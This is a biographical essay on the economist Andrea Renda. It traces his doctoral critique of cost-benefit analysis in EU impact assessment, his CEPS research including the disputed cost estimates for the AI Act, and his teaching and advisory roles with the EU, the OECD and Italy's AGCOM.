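# Andrea Renda: his career from law and economics to Director of Research at CEPS

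## Training in law and economics, and the argument of his doctoral thesis

Andrea Renda is an Italian scholar of law and economics, which uses economics to study the incentives legal rules create and the effects they have. He is Director of Research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that dates from 1983 and that in 2023 drew more than 40 per cent of its net revenue from grants and contracts with EU institutions. He has advised the people who write the EU's rules for AI. His CEPS staff page, *Andrea Renda*, lists him as a former member of the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI. European Sources Online's catalogue page *Renda, Andrea* lists a September 2022 paper he wrote with three co-authors on how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, fits with its other digital laws.

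### Degrees and the years before the thesis

Renda graduated cum laude in economics from LUISS university in Rome in 1995. A year later he completed the European Master in Law and Economics with distinction, according to L&E LAB's *Prof. Andrea Renda*, a LUISS research group's profile of him. ITIF's *Andrea Renda*, a profile by a Washington think tank on technology policy, places the master's at the University of Hamburg. For the years that followed, it lists six years of academic work at LUISS, one year as a visiting professor at New York Law School, and consulting for NERA, a firm of economists, from January 2002 to June 2004. He joined CEPS in 2005 (CEPS, 2023).

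Renda defended his doctoral thesis, *Law and Economics in the RIA World*, at Erasmus University Rotterdam on 7 April 2011, when he had been at CEPS for six years. The thesis grew out of his work there. Renda (2011) traces the idea to 2005, when he began to read the European Commission's impact assessments systematically and found no real consideration of individual incentives in them. His later work for the Commission on antitrust damages reinforced this criticism, because officials wanted the euro figures and he thought the analysis of incentives was more useful.

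An impact assessment, or regulatory impact analysis (the "RIA" of the title), is a study of a rule's likely effects and the alternatives that officials carry out before adopting the rule. They define the problem, list the options (always including doing nothing), gather data, compare the options, name the one they prefer and say how they will check the results later. Renda's criticism is mostly about the comparison of options.

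### The Kaldor-Hicks criterion and its two careers

An official who compares options needs a standard for judging which is better. Under the Pareto criterion, the strictest in economics, a change is an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Almost every public rule makes somebody worse off, so applying this criterion would in effect give each citizen a veto, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi dismissed it as pointless for policy. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks had already loosened it in 1939. Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, a change is efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do.

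A hypothetical rule that brings a rich person 100 euros and costs a poor person 80 has a net benefit of 20 euros, so it passes the test. If the rich person gave the poor person 80 euros, the rule would also satisfy the Pareto criterion, because one would still be 20 euros better off and the other no worse off. But the test doesn't require this payment. Without it, the poor person is 80 euros poorer and the official still records a gain for society. Kaldor regarded compensation as a political question on which an economist, as an economist, could hardly give an opinion.

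In his history of the test, Renda recounts a 1978 symposium in Chicago where lawyers and economists debated whether judges should use it to decide cases. Richard Posner, the best-known champion of the economic analysis of law, argued that they should. Mario Rizzo, an economist of the Austrian school, answered that identifying the efficient legal rule takes far too much information for efficiency to be a practical standard. The sceptics prevailed, and efficiency never became the sole ground for judgment in American courts.

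Three years later, in 1981, President Reagan's Executive Order 12,291 also brought the same criterion into federal rulemaking by requiring agencies to carry out regulatory impact analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, gained the power to send a rule back until the agency produced a satisfactory cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis measures a rule's benefits and costs in money, and the rule meets the Kaldor-Hicks criterion if the benefits are greater. The Commission started its own, less numerical system in 2003, and by 2011 about fifty jurisdictions had some form of regulatory impact analysis.

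How a standard too demanding for judges could suit agencies is less of a puzzle than Renda makes it. A judge has two parties and a case file, while an agency has specialist staff and can consult the public. Renda himself mentions that OIRA employs toxicologists and environmental experts alongside its lawyers and economists. Rizzo's objection is therefore somewhat weaker when applied to agencies. The objections about who gains and what a price measures remain just as strong, and the thesis relies on them much more heavily.

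### Who gains, and what a price measures

The Kaldor-Hicks criterion treats a euro as worth the same to everybody. Renda finds this strange, since early neoclassical economists such as Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou knew that extra income matters less to people the more they have. The result of the invented rule changes if the rich person has an income of 100,000 euros, the poor person has 10,000, and someone with ten times the income gets a tenth of the benefit from each extra euro. The poor person's loss of 80 euros is then equivalent to a loss of 800 for the rich person, who gains only 100, so the rule fails by 700 instead of passing by 20.

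The factor of ten is an assumption, and no existing instrument could confirm it. Economists had no way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, so they used money instead. Renda argues that counting every euro equally is also an assumption, and that most of the evidence is against it.

He also distrusts the figures that go into the sum. Analysts infer how strongly people want something from what they would pay for it, but a poor person may want clean air badly and still offer little. People also usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Suppose the poor person could pay at most 80 euros to stop the rule but would want 130 to accept it. The rule passes by 20 euros if analysts use the first figure and fails by 30 if they use the second. The textbook solution is to count gains by what people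 would pay and losses by what they would accept. Renda replies that reliable figures for the losses are very hard to get and that most estimates are greatly exaggerated.

The test also has a logical flaw, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. A move from one state of affairs to another can pass it, and then the move back can pass it too.

Valuation is even more problematic where there is no market to observe. To put a price on a life, analysts often look at wages. If, for illustration, workers accept an extra 500 euros a year for a job that raises their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 such workers together receive 5 million euros for one expected death, and 5 million becomes the "value of a statistical life". The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman object that values reached in this way are too low. They also object to discounting,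 the practice of counting future benefits for less than present ones. A benefit of 1 million euros fifty years from now counts for about 34,000 today at a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, and about 228,000 at 3 per cent. The choice of rate alone can decide whether a rule that protects a forest for the next century passes or fails. Renda agrees with both objections.

### Four proposals

As a remedy, he proposes that officials rely less on putting a money value on every effect, study incentives and how people really behave, and take account of social norms. He also wants them to find a way to value lives and the environment other than individual willingness to pay.

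Renda is more moderate on money values than his criticism would suggest. He would keep Kaldor-Hicks as one criterion among several, and he thinks full cost-benefit analysis suits only a narrow set of the questions the Commission faces. It makes little sense, for example, when the choice is between harmonising national laws and having each country recognise the others' products.

Radio spectrum is his best example of why forecasts of economic gains should consider incentives. Ronald Coase, a founder of law and economics, proposed in 1959 that holders of radio frequencies should be able to trade them. In 2004 a study for the Commission estimated that trading, combined with flexible use, would bring Europe 8 to 9 billion euros a year. None of that gain had appeared by 2011. This is weak evidence against the estimate, because the Commission never managed to change spectrum policy in the member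 states. But trade was also very thin in New Zealand, Australia and the United States, which had opened such markets early. Renda's explanation is that a firm that sells a frequency either leaves the market or creates a competitor, so it asks a price that no buyer will meet. He would rather have firms state at regular intervals what a frequency is worth to them, so that the authorities can reassign it when it is badly used.

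He used online copyright as his example for social norms. In his view, fifteen years of enforcement had achieved nothing, and he cited a survey in which 94 per cent of online music consumers said they were unwilling to pay. He argued that harsher penalties, such as the French "three strikes" rule against repeat downloaders, would fail because users thought them unfair. He advised the industry to stop charging small amounts per song, offer streaming instead of copies, and include a flat fee in the internet subscription. The streaming services that later came to dominate recorded music work much like this, except that listeners mostly pay the service rather than their internet provider.

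Renda has the least to offer on how to value lives and the environment. He wants policymakers to make some welfare judgments without adding up preferences, and he draws on the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who would treat basic needs this way and leave the rest to individual choice. More broadly, Renda wants elected politicians to set the goals and wants impact assessments to show whether a proposal serves them, an approach he calls "policy coherence". Officials will still have to decide whether saving a particular wetland is worth 10 million euros or 100 million, and this approach does not give them the answer.

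### How far the argument answers the defenders

Posner defended Kaldor-Hicks as a "tolerable, and more to the point, administrable approximation" of the Pareto criterion. John Graham, who ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006, adds that the test accounts for everyone's preferences and how strong they are, and lets others inspect the weights. The economist Robert Hahn wrote a short book in 2005, *In Defense of the Economic Analysis of Regulation*, mostly to rebut the charge that the method is biased against regulation.

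Renda is most effective against Posner's more ambitious claim that people who did not know their future place in society would consent to the test, because they could expect to gain overall across many rules. Renda answers that this claim never convinced economists or philosophers. Graham himself concedes that some people may lose even in the long run, and would therefore add a separate check for the poorest.

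Renda has some evidence against the claim that officials can administer the test. In 2000, nearly twenty years after Reagan's order, Hahn and Robert Litan found that American agencies had quantified both costs and benefits in fewer than a third of cases, and had calculated the net present value of a rule in only 28 per cent. These figures are consistent with both Hahn's conclusion that agencies should do the analysis better and Renda's view that they should do less of it. But Renda admits that the alternatives scholars have proposed may all be too costly and sophisticated for agencies to use routinely, which tips the balance towards Posner.

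The most serious defence concerns distribution. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two scholars of law and economics, argue that rules should aim at efficiency and that governments should redistribute through taxes. In the invented case, a government could adopt the rule, tax the rich person 90 euros and give them to the poor person. Each would then be 10 euros better off, whereas blocking the rule leaves both where they started. Renda has five replies:

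- A rule can hit regions, age groups and classes in complicated ways, and the tax system may be too blunt to find the people who lost.
- The right payment depends on what the losers would accept, so the measurement problem returns.
- For some risks, almost no sum would be enough.
- People change their behaviour in response to the tax.
- They may also change it in advance, because they expect the redistribution.

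Taxes are blunt, which is a good reason to look at who bears the cost of a rule before adopting it. The points about behaviour are weaker, since people also adjust when a government redistributes through legal rules. None of the five points shows that taxes are the worse tool in general. But the defence depends on a transfer that a parliament may never vote for, and without it the poor person in the example is 80 euros worse off.

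Renda accepts one argument for cost-benefit analysis, from the legal scholar Eric Posner. Elected politicians know less than their agencies do, and a compulsory cost-benefit analysis makes the agencies show their reasoning. Politicians may want that even if they care little about efficiency. Renda thinks this is the only way modern law and economics can still justify the practice, and he worries that it distorts the incentives of everyone involved. His own standard, policy coherence, has a similar weakness, because a government that judges its proposals against its own goals will tend to judge them leniently. He grants that policy coherence might make assessments harder to challenge in court for a missing or incomplete cost-benefit analysis. Even a crude net figure gives opponents something to recalculate, though he would say that officials can quickly produce a positive one with a little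 manipulation.

Hicks ended up somewhere between the two camps. In 1983 he wrote that an economist should estimate the gains and losses to each section of the population and suggest improvements to the plan, but not weigh the gains against the losses. An assessment of the invented rule along these lines would list a gain of 100 for the rich person and a loss of 80 for the poor one, but not the net gain of 20.

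## Research at CEPS from 2005 to 2023: measuring the effects of EU rules

Renda spent his first years at CEPS checking whether the Commission's impact assessments contained what they were supposed to. In 2006 he compared the first 75, completed between 2003 and 2005, with what politicians had promised, and concluded that those years had produced a "sea of disappointment".

From 2006 to 2009 he also coordinated the European Network for Better Regulation, a Commission-funded research project on impact assessment, according to a short biography by GEG, a French think tank. Governments were using the term "impact assessment" for very different documents, so the network's experts first had to agree on a definition. They counted an assessment only if it belonged to a mandatory, consistent system and looked at effects outside government, which ruled out budget estimates. Apart from the Commission,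 only two countries in the network's database, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, had produced a sufficient number of assessments by the end of 2008.

### The scorecard of 475 assessments

Researchers did this kind of checking with scorecards, which Robert Hahn had brought into the field. To make one, they check each assessment against a fixed list of items, such as whether it covers environmental effects or puts a money value on costs, and count how often each item appears. In his thesis, Renda reports the results of an unpublished CEPS scorecard of all 475 assessments that the Commission completed from 2003 to 2009.

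The assessments had become much more complete. In 2005 fewer than 30 per cent considered environmental effects and fewer than 70 per cent considered economic or social ones. By 2009 the environmental share had reached 60 per cent, and almost every assessment covered the other two. Officials also more often used discount rates and tested whether their results depended on their assumptions. But only about 30 per cent of assessments gave the net benefits or the cost-effectiveness of the options. Renda points out that many of them dealt with non-binding communications, for which nobody should expect a full calculation.

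A scorecard can show whether an impact assessment has a section on competitiveness, but not whether the section is good. Renda knew this, and wrote that some officials still treated impact assessment as box-ticking. He also thought the Commission had never decided what a good assessment was. American agencies have to show net benefits, while the Impact Assessment Board, the internal body that checked the Commission's drafts, had only fairly general guidelines. He also complained that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rewrote proposals without anyone updating the assessments. He wanted the Commission to use its assessments to resist amendments that went against the evidence, or at least to make the other two institutions take political responsibility for them.

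### Antitrust damages

In 2007 Renda led a team of law and economics researchers that the Commission had hired to study possible reforms to private antitrust lawsuits. Victims of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly fix prices, had long been able to sue for damages in national courts, but hardly any did, and the Commission wanted to encourage justified claims.

The team's first task was to estimate the benefits of more effective lawsuits, before anyone had chosen the reforms that would bring them about. Renda thought the reforms should be chosen first, because the costs depend heavily on them. The team estimated the benefits anyway, mostly by comparison with the United States. It estimated that victims were missing out on between 5.7 and 23.3 billion euros, and that lawyers' and court fees would be 15 to 20 per cent of the damages recovered.

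The second task was to compare seven types of reform, including group lawsuits and easier access to evidence. Each had four or five variants. In its interim report, the team ranked 1,728 combinations, and doing nothing was among the best options.

To narrow these down, the team modelled the decisions of the people involved. For a firm considering joining a cartel, the expected penalty is the chance of a public conviction times the fine, plus the chance of a successful private claim times the damages, plus the harm to its reputation. In Renda's example, the authorities convict 15 per cent of cartels and the fine is 50 million euros, so the expected fine is 7.5 million. Private lawsuits add a 10 per cent chance of paying 100 million, which raises the expected penalty by 10 million to 17.5 million, before any harm to reputation.

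The victim's decision needs a second formula. In slightly condensed form, a victim sues if

*p* × (*wD* − *T*) + (1 − *p*) × (*S* − *C*) > 0

where *p* is the chance that the case goes to trial, *w* the chance of winning there, *D* the damages and *T* the cost of a trial. *S* is the amount the victim would get in a settlement and *C* the cost of reaching one.

A hypothetical victim has a claim of 100,000 euros, a 40 per cent chance of winning and trial costs of 60,000. Half of such cases settle, for 25,000 euros at a cost of 10,000. The victim expects to lose 20,000 at trial or gain 15,000 from a settlement, an average loss of 2,500, and so does not sue. If the law doubles the damages and nothing else changes, the average becomes a gain of 17,500 and the victim sues. But someone with only a 25 per cent chance of winning would now sue too, with an expected gain of 2,500 euros. The reform therefore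 encourages a weak claim along with a good one, an effect not shown in the headline figure of 5.7 to 23.3 billion.

This is why Renda complained that the Commission was "chiefly interested" in the total, which he regarded as little more than a communication tool. He didn't blame the officials, who were perhaps the most competent he had worked with and who had to prove net benefits to the Impact Assessment Board. He said the Board later praised the team's qualitative comparison of reform packages. So the officials may have overestimated how much the Board cared about the total, although the team had supplied that too.

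The incentive analysis also had a gap, because it could show that double damages would attract weak claims but not how many. A politician would want to know the number before voting for double damages. The Commission went on to propose a package that included group lawsuits covering every victim who did not opt out, and gave courts discretion to make losing defendants pay the claimant's costs.

### The turn to compliance costs

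Much of his later contract work was about the costs of regulation. GEG lists a pilot project on administrative burdens, three studies of the combined cost of EU rules, and a study for the Commission's Secretariat-General on how to assess the costs and benefits of regulation. His 2013 map of the kinds of regulatory cost and benefit went into the Better Regulation Toolbox, the Commission's handbook for its officials. He also kept commenting on the Commission's regulatory system from outside. European Sources Online lists a CEPS report of May 2015 in which he asked whether the Commission's new package on better regulation was "too good to be true". It also lists his CEPS report of February 2019 on the ethics and governance of AI.

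Renda became head of GRID, the CEPS unit on Global Governance, Regulation, Innovation and the Digital Economy, before he became Director of Research on 1 November 2023. GEG's biography, which dates from September 2017 or later, lists him as head of GRID and senior research fellow.

The best known of the cost studies is the one for the AI Act, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). Renda led the project. CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, wrote the study as outside contractors for the Commission to use in its own impact assessment.

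### How the 17 per cent came about

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. ITIF lists the high-risk areas in the Commission's 2021 proposal as critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as access to credit, law enforcement, border control and the courts. AI in products already subject to safety rules, such as machines and medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

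To estimate the cost of complying with the duties, Renda and colleagues defined one "AI unit" as 200,000 dollars, or 170,000 euros, which they assumed was the cost of developing a typical custom-made system. A system that costs 340,000 euros counts as two units and has twice the estimated compliance cost.

They then used the Standard Cost Model, which breaks a legal duty down into tasks, estimates the time each takes and multiplies it by a wage. They took the times from tables the German government uses and set the wage at 32 euros an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. Some duties also required extra staff or purchases.

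| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of those hours (€) | Extra staff and purchases (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: representative and checked for bias | 86.3 | 2,763 | 0 | 2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37.2 | 1,190 | 3,200 | 4,390 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | 3,627 | 0 | 3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | 864 | 6,900 | 7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | 2,533 | 8,200 | 10,733 |
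| All five | 343.0 | 10,977 | 18,300 | 29,277 |

Dividing 29,277 by 170,000 gives 17.2 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the cost comes from the fourth column, which contains round assumptions, such as a tenth of a data scientist's year for human oversight and 5,000 euros for outside security tests. The team admitted that oversight was hard to price, because nobody knew how many existing systems fell short or what kind of oversight the law would accept. Companies also told the team that 32 euros an hour was too low. Doubling the wage for the 343 hours alone would raise the percentage to about 24.

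The 17 per cent doesn't include the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. The team assumed that an independent certifier, known as a notified body, would examine each product. The developer would spend 150 hours on the paperwork, a figure taken from laptops, at a cost of 4,800 euros, and the certifier would charge 18,200 euros for review, testing and audit. The total is 23,000 euros, or 13.5 per cent of the cost of an AI unit. If the product already has to pass a similar check, the extra cost falls to 16,800 euros, or about 10 per cent. A developer who starts from nothing would therefore pay roughly 31 per cent in all.

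Most developers already do some of what the rule requires, so the team also estimated a business-as-usual factor, the share of the cost that firms would bear anyway. It assumed that this share was half for the IT industry and lower for sectors that worked less with data, but that those sectors would catch up over time. On these assumptions, the average share reaches 36 per cent by 2025, which lowers the cost estimate from 17 per cent to 11 per cent. The team guessed both the ceiling of one half and the speed of catching up.

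### The dispute over 31 billion euros

Mueller (2021) put the cost much higher, at 31 billion euros over five years, and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation published these estimates in July 2021 in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*

CEPS replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), accusing the Center of applying the 17 per cent to all AI spending, although the support study had assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk. CEPS added that even for those systems, the full 17 per cent applies only to firms that do not already meet any of the requirements.

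The first objection is that the 17 per cent applies only to spending on high-risk systems. If Europe spends 100 million euros on AI, 10 million of it on high-risk systems, the five requirements cost 1.7 million euros, or 1.7 per cent of the total. A company that makes only high-risk systems still faces the full 17 per cent.

The totals below show how much depends on this choice. They add up the support study's yearly projections for 2021 to 2025, using the higher of its two forecasts for the European AI market.

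| Share of AI spending covered | What the total includes | Cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Five requirements, no business-as-usual saving | €31.3 billion |
| 35% | The same | €11.0 billion |
| 10% | The same | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Five requirements, after the saving | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | As above, plus conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |

The top row matches Mueller's number almost exactly. In his defence, Mueller told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that the Commission had picked 10 per cent arbitrarily, and that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy. The 10 per cent was an assumption, as he said, and Renda and colleagues had written that the true share was unknown. But 35 per cent is a poor estimate of that share, because the proposal covered only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covered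 systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not timetabling software. Even 35 per cent would bring the cost to only 11 billion.

Mueller had a better reply on business as usual. He asked why the law was needed if firms already do what it requires. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to the goodwill of companies. That is a reason to bind the firms that do too little, but Mueller's point also affects the comparison of costs and benefits. The law changes little at a firm that already complies, so an estimate that counts lower costs for such firms should count smaller benefits too. The support study described the risks of AI at length but put no money value on preventing them, so its figures cannot show whether the benefits exceed the costs.

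### The cost for a small firm

The two sides also argued about quality management systems, the written procedures by which a firm controls how it develops and checks its products. The proposal required every provider of a high-risk system to have one. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up and getting a first product through its assessment would cost between 193,000 and 330,000 euros, plus 71,400 a year for maintenance. Most of the yearly cost is the salary of one full-time employee. The numbers came largely from one expert on medical software at Philips, who had a firm of 100 employees in mind. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the team's workshop found these numbers the most realistic.

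Mueller wrote that a small business could pay up to 400,000 euros. CEPS answered that he had probably added 330,000 and 71,400. But the support study also adds these two costs, and gives a range of 264,400 to 401,450 euros for the first year of a 100-person firm that has no such system. Mueller's mistake was to apply the top of that range to small businesses, which Tech Monitor defines as having up to 50 employees. For a firm of 50, the support study gives 216,000 to 319,000 euros.

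The Commission also overstated its case when it told Tech Monitor that most of these companies already had quality management systems and so would face no additional costs. According to the support study, a 100-person firm that only has to upgrade its system still pays between 117,750 and 174,800 euros at the start.

Part of the confusion came from mixing up two documents. In August 2021, Haataja and Bryson examined the Commission's cost analysis independently of both camps in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*. They stressed that the support study and the Commission's own impact assessment are separate sources, because the Commission used the contractors' figures but left out some categories of cost. They wrote that the Center had missed this. *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, published by ITIF, reports that Commission staff said including quality management,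 one of the omitted categories, would be "misleading". In the same article, Mueller says that his own figure does include it. His statement is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the five requirements alone come to 31.3 billion.

### What the estimate leaves out

Renda and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates left out some costs. They excluded outside legal advice, for which they found fees of 250 to 1,600 euros an hour. At those rates, a hypothetical developer who needed 40 hours would pay 10,000 to 64,000 euros, or 6 to 38 per cent of the cost of an AI unit. The estimates also excluded the cost of delay while a product waits for its certificate, and most of the one-off costs of the first years, when certifiers would be scarce and expensive.

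A bigger problem is that the totals assume certifiers examine each system individually. Experts interviewed by the team said that certifiers seldom if ever examine medical software this way, because nobody can test it exhaustively, and the team concluded that the method did not seem feasible for AI. The alternative is to certify a firm's quality management system, which costs far more at the start but becomes cheaper with each further product. The team could not say how many firms would choose this option, so the 4.4 billion excludes its cost.

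The law has also changed since. The five requirements came from a 2020 Commission White Paper, and the team finished its manuscript in April 2021, the same month the Commission formally proposed the AI Act. The Act came into force more than three years later, after Parliament and the Council amended it. The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties in two steps, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

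Newer figures come from industry and still rely on the older ones. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued for the delay in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. She put the initial cost for a 50-person firm at 320,000 to 600,000 euros. She credited the lower figure to the 2021 support study, where about 320,000 is the most such a firm would pay. The higher figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, and half of it is a yearly operating cost. For the whole economy, she gave a cost of 3.3 billion euros a year, compared with the 1.45 billion that Renda and colleagues projected for the EU in 2025, including conformity assessment. Their upper estimate for the five requirements worldwide in that year was also 3.3 billion, but Bonefeld-Dahl cited her association's own briefing, so the match may be a coincidence.

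She also describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. It developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. Some of the companies that Renda's team interviewed had said they might avoid high-risk AI for the same reason. The team noted that this would lower the total cost of compliance, which is correct by its method because a firm that gives up a product has nothing to comply with. The total doesn't include the loss of the camera. To estimate such losses, the team would have had to model how firms decide, as Renda had done for cartel victims in 2007.

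## Teaching posts and advice to the EU, the OECD and national governments

Renda has taught at universities alongside his work at CEPS since 2006. His titles vary between biographies, so the table below uses the institution's own wording where available. The European University Institute (EUI), a graduate university in Florence, gives him two titles on his staff page, "Part-time Professor" in the heading and adjunct professor in the text. His staff page at the College of Europe in Bruges, where many future EU officials study, lists him as "Visiting Professor since 2007". Most of the other dates come from L&E LAB, and those of the Google chair come from PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels network for people who work in EU affairs.

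| Dates | Institution | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2014 | LUISS, Rome | Adjunct Professor | Economic analysis of law, antitrust, EU policymaking |
| 2006–2010 | Erasmus University Rotterdam | Lecturer | Competition and regulation |
| Since 2007 | College of Europe | Visiting Professor | Impact assessment for business, later also competition policy and the digital economy |
| 2011–2013 | EUI | Jean Monnet Fellow | Research on better regulation, private regulation and internet policy |
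| 2012–2013 | EUI | Morris Tabaksblat Visiting Chair | Private actors and globalisation |
| 2012–2016 | Fudan University, Shanghai | Lecturer | Business law |
| 2016–2017 | Duke Law School | Adjunct Professor | Law and economics |
| September 2017–August 2020 | College of Europe | Google Chair for Digital Innovation | Policies for digital innovation |
| Later | EUI School of Transnational Governance | Part-time Professor | Digital policy |

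Renda taught in Rotterdam on the master's programme he had completed ten years earlier. He also lectured in Stockholm and Jordan between 2008 and 2015.

His teaching has followed his research, from antitrust and impact assessment towards digital technology. He has been responsible for a course on regulatory impact assessment for business at the College of Europe since 2007. The Google chair added a course, "Policies for Digital Innovation", open to all the economics students and some of the politics students. The College lists online platforms, the data-driven economy and AI among the chair's main topics. In Florence, according to his CEPS staff page, he teaches "Regulation of Emerging Technologies" and a course on the ethics and governance of AI. He also coordinates executive training on subjects such as digital identity and blockchain.

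### Ways of advising a government

Renda has written studies commissioned by governments, which set the questions and pay for a report that nobody has to act on. His cost study for the AI Act was one of these. An earlier one, *Does EU Regulation Hinder or Stimulate Innovation?* (2014), which he co-wrote, recommended that all future EU legislation should include a test for harm to innovation. The Commission cited the research in a later policy paper, according to *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, a critical report published in early 2018 by the American watchdog group Campaign for Accountability.

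Renda served on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed in 2018. In April 2019 the group published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The guidelines were voluntary for companies, but they probably had more effect on the law than any other advice Renda has helped to give. In his introduction to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Italy's communications regulator (Renda, de Minico and Imperiali, 2026), Renda writes that the AI Act as first proposed put the guidelines into legal terms.

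As a former member, Renda may overrate the group, but at least four of the seven requirements in its guidelines have counterparts in the list of duties whose cost his team estimated in 2021: human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. The guidelines were published in the name of the whole group, so they don't show which ideas were his.

He has also been vice-chair of ESIR, the Commission's expert group on the economic and societal impact of research and innovation. The European University Association's *Call for applications European Commission expert group* describes a group of up to 21 people whom the Commission selects from applicants and appoints in a personal capacity. They write policy briefs, mainly for the Commission's research department, which is not bound by their advice. According to EU Reporter's *High-level experts to advise the Commission on research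 and innovation policy* (2026), the group worked in 2024 and 2025 on technologies with both civil and military uses, long-term research strategies, and the innovation gap within the EU. Its priorities for 2026–27 include productivity, emerging technologies, and cooperation in security and defence.

In October 2020, Renda joined the international advisory board of the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). The board advises the panel, which consists of members of the Parliament. Filote and Furman (2024) describe the panel's job as giving the Parliament's members independent, expert assessments of new science and technology.

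### Chairing a group: the OECD and AGCOM

The chair of a group has more say over its agenda than an ordinary member, but not necessarily over what it publishes. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards. Under its rules for AI expert groups (OECD, 2024), OECD staff choose each group's co-chairs after consulting member countries, and staff also draft the reports. The co-chairs help plan the work and run the meetings, which takes three to five hours a month, and the OECD does not pay them a fee or travel expenses. The group aims for full consensus, but a broad majority of at least half the participants plus one can be enough.

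Renda co-chairs the expert group on AI risk and accountability. An older OECD page names his fellow co-chairs as Nozha Boujemaa of the furniture company IKEA and Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology. Standards bodies and governments had produced many different frameworks for managing the risks of AI, and a company working in several countries might have to satisfy more than one. The group planned to deal with this in five steps:

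1. Map the existing frameworks onto a common one that the OECD had already developed.
2. Compare their concepts and terms, and look for gaps.
3. Turn the results into good practice for companies.
4. Examine how well certification schemes fit the OECD's standards.
5. Build an online tool for comparing the frameworks.

The third step has produced the most. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* describes practical guidance on due diligence, or how companies in the AI business should identify, prevent and remedy the harm their systems cause. Expert groups can't issue official guidance, so two OECD working parties oversaw the project. The guidance credits the expert group, which has more than 100 members, with the work behind it. It is meant to help companies and is not binding.

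The rules make it hard to identify a co-chair's contribution, but Renda co-wrote one short article published on the OECD's AI site, with Saurabh Mishra and Amin Aria, in December 2023. They argued that the principles of reliability engineering, which are used to predict and prevent failures in machines, can also make AI systems safer. According to a disclaimer under his OECD profile, such articles give the authors' own opinions.

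In Italy, Renda has led a similar committee. An undated OECD speaker page lists him as chair of the AI committee of the Italian telecommunications and media regulator, AGCOM, which it mistakenly calls "OFCOM", the name of the British regulator. AGCOM appointed him "coordinatore" of six outside experts in *Istituzione di un Comitato sull'intelligenza artificiale nei settori di competenza dell'Autorità* (2024), the decision of 24 January 2024 that created the committee. The experts are unpaid. They study what AI means for the sectors AGCOM oversees, report to its governing council from time to time, and can make proposals or answer requests for an opinion. A year later, AGCOM's *Delibera 2/25/CONS* (2025) added the law professor Giovanna De Minico and Andrea Imperiali.

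The 2026 report is the committee's first comprehensive one. Renda wrote the introduction and conclusions, and other members wrote the chapters on copyright, disinformation, young people and AGCOM's legal powers. Together they recommended that AGCOM, which isn't bound by the report, hire its own AI auditors and data scientists so that it can inspect algorithms without relying on the companies. They also proposed a permanent observatory to monitor bias and discrimination, and a supervised setting in which companies could try out AI systems.

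### Fellowships and the Brookings/CEPS forum

A fellowship is the most personal of these arrangements, because a government picks one person to advise its officials. In 2014–2015 Renda held a "Prometeo" scholarship from the government of Ecuador to help its national planning secretariat design regulatory policy. In 2023 he was a Distinguished Fellow advising the Commission's department for industry and the single market. Such advice isn't binding either, and it is harder for outsiders to judge than a published study because it can stay inside a ministry.

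Unlike all of these, the Forum for Cooperation on AI is run by two think tanks, CEPS and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Renda is one of its directors. Governments take part but don't have to follow its recommendations. The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an Australian library of policy research, lists one of the forum's papers, *Global AI cooperation on the ground*, under his name. The paper recommends that governments do joint research on AI for monitoring climate change and on technologies that let people use data without exposing private information.

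### Which roles are current

Most of his biographies are undated. The CEPS page appears to be from late 2023. The OECD speaker page must be later than January 2024, because it mentions the AGCOM committee.

| Role | Status |
|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, member | Ended |
| Fellow advising the Commission's industry department | Ended (2023 only) |
| STOA international advisory board, member | Held in late 2023 |
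| OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, co-chair | Held in 2024 or later |
| Brookings/CEPS forum, co-director | Held in 2024 or later |
| AGCOM's AI committee, coordinator | First term ended in early 2026 |
| ESIR, vice-chair | Probably current, for 2026–27 |

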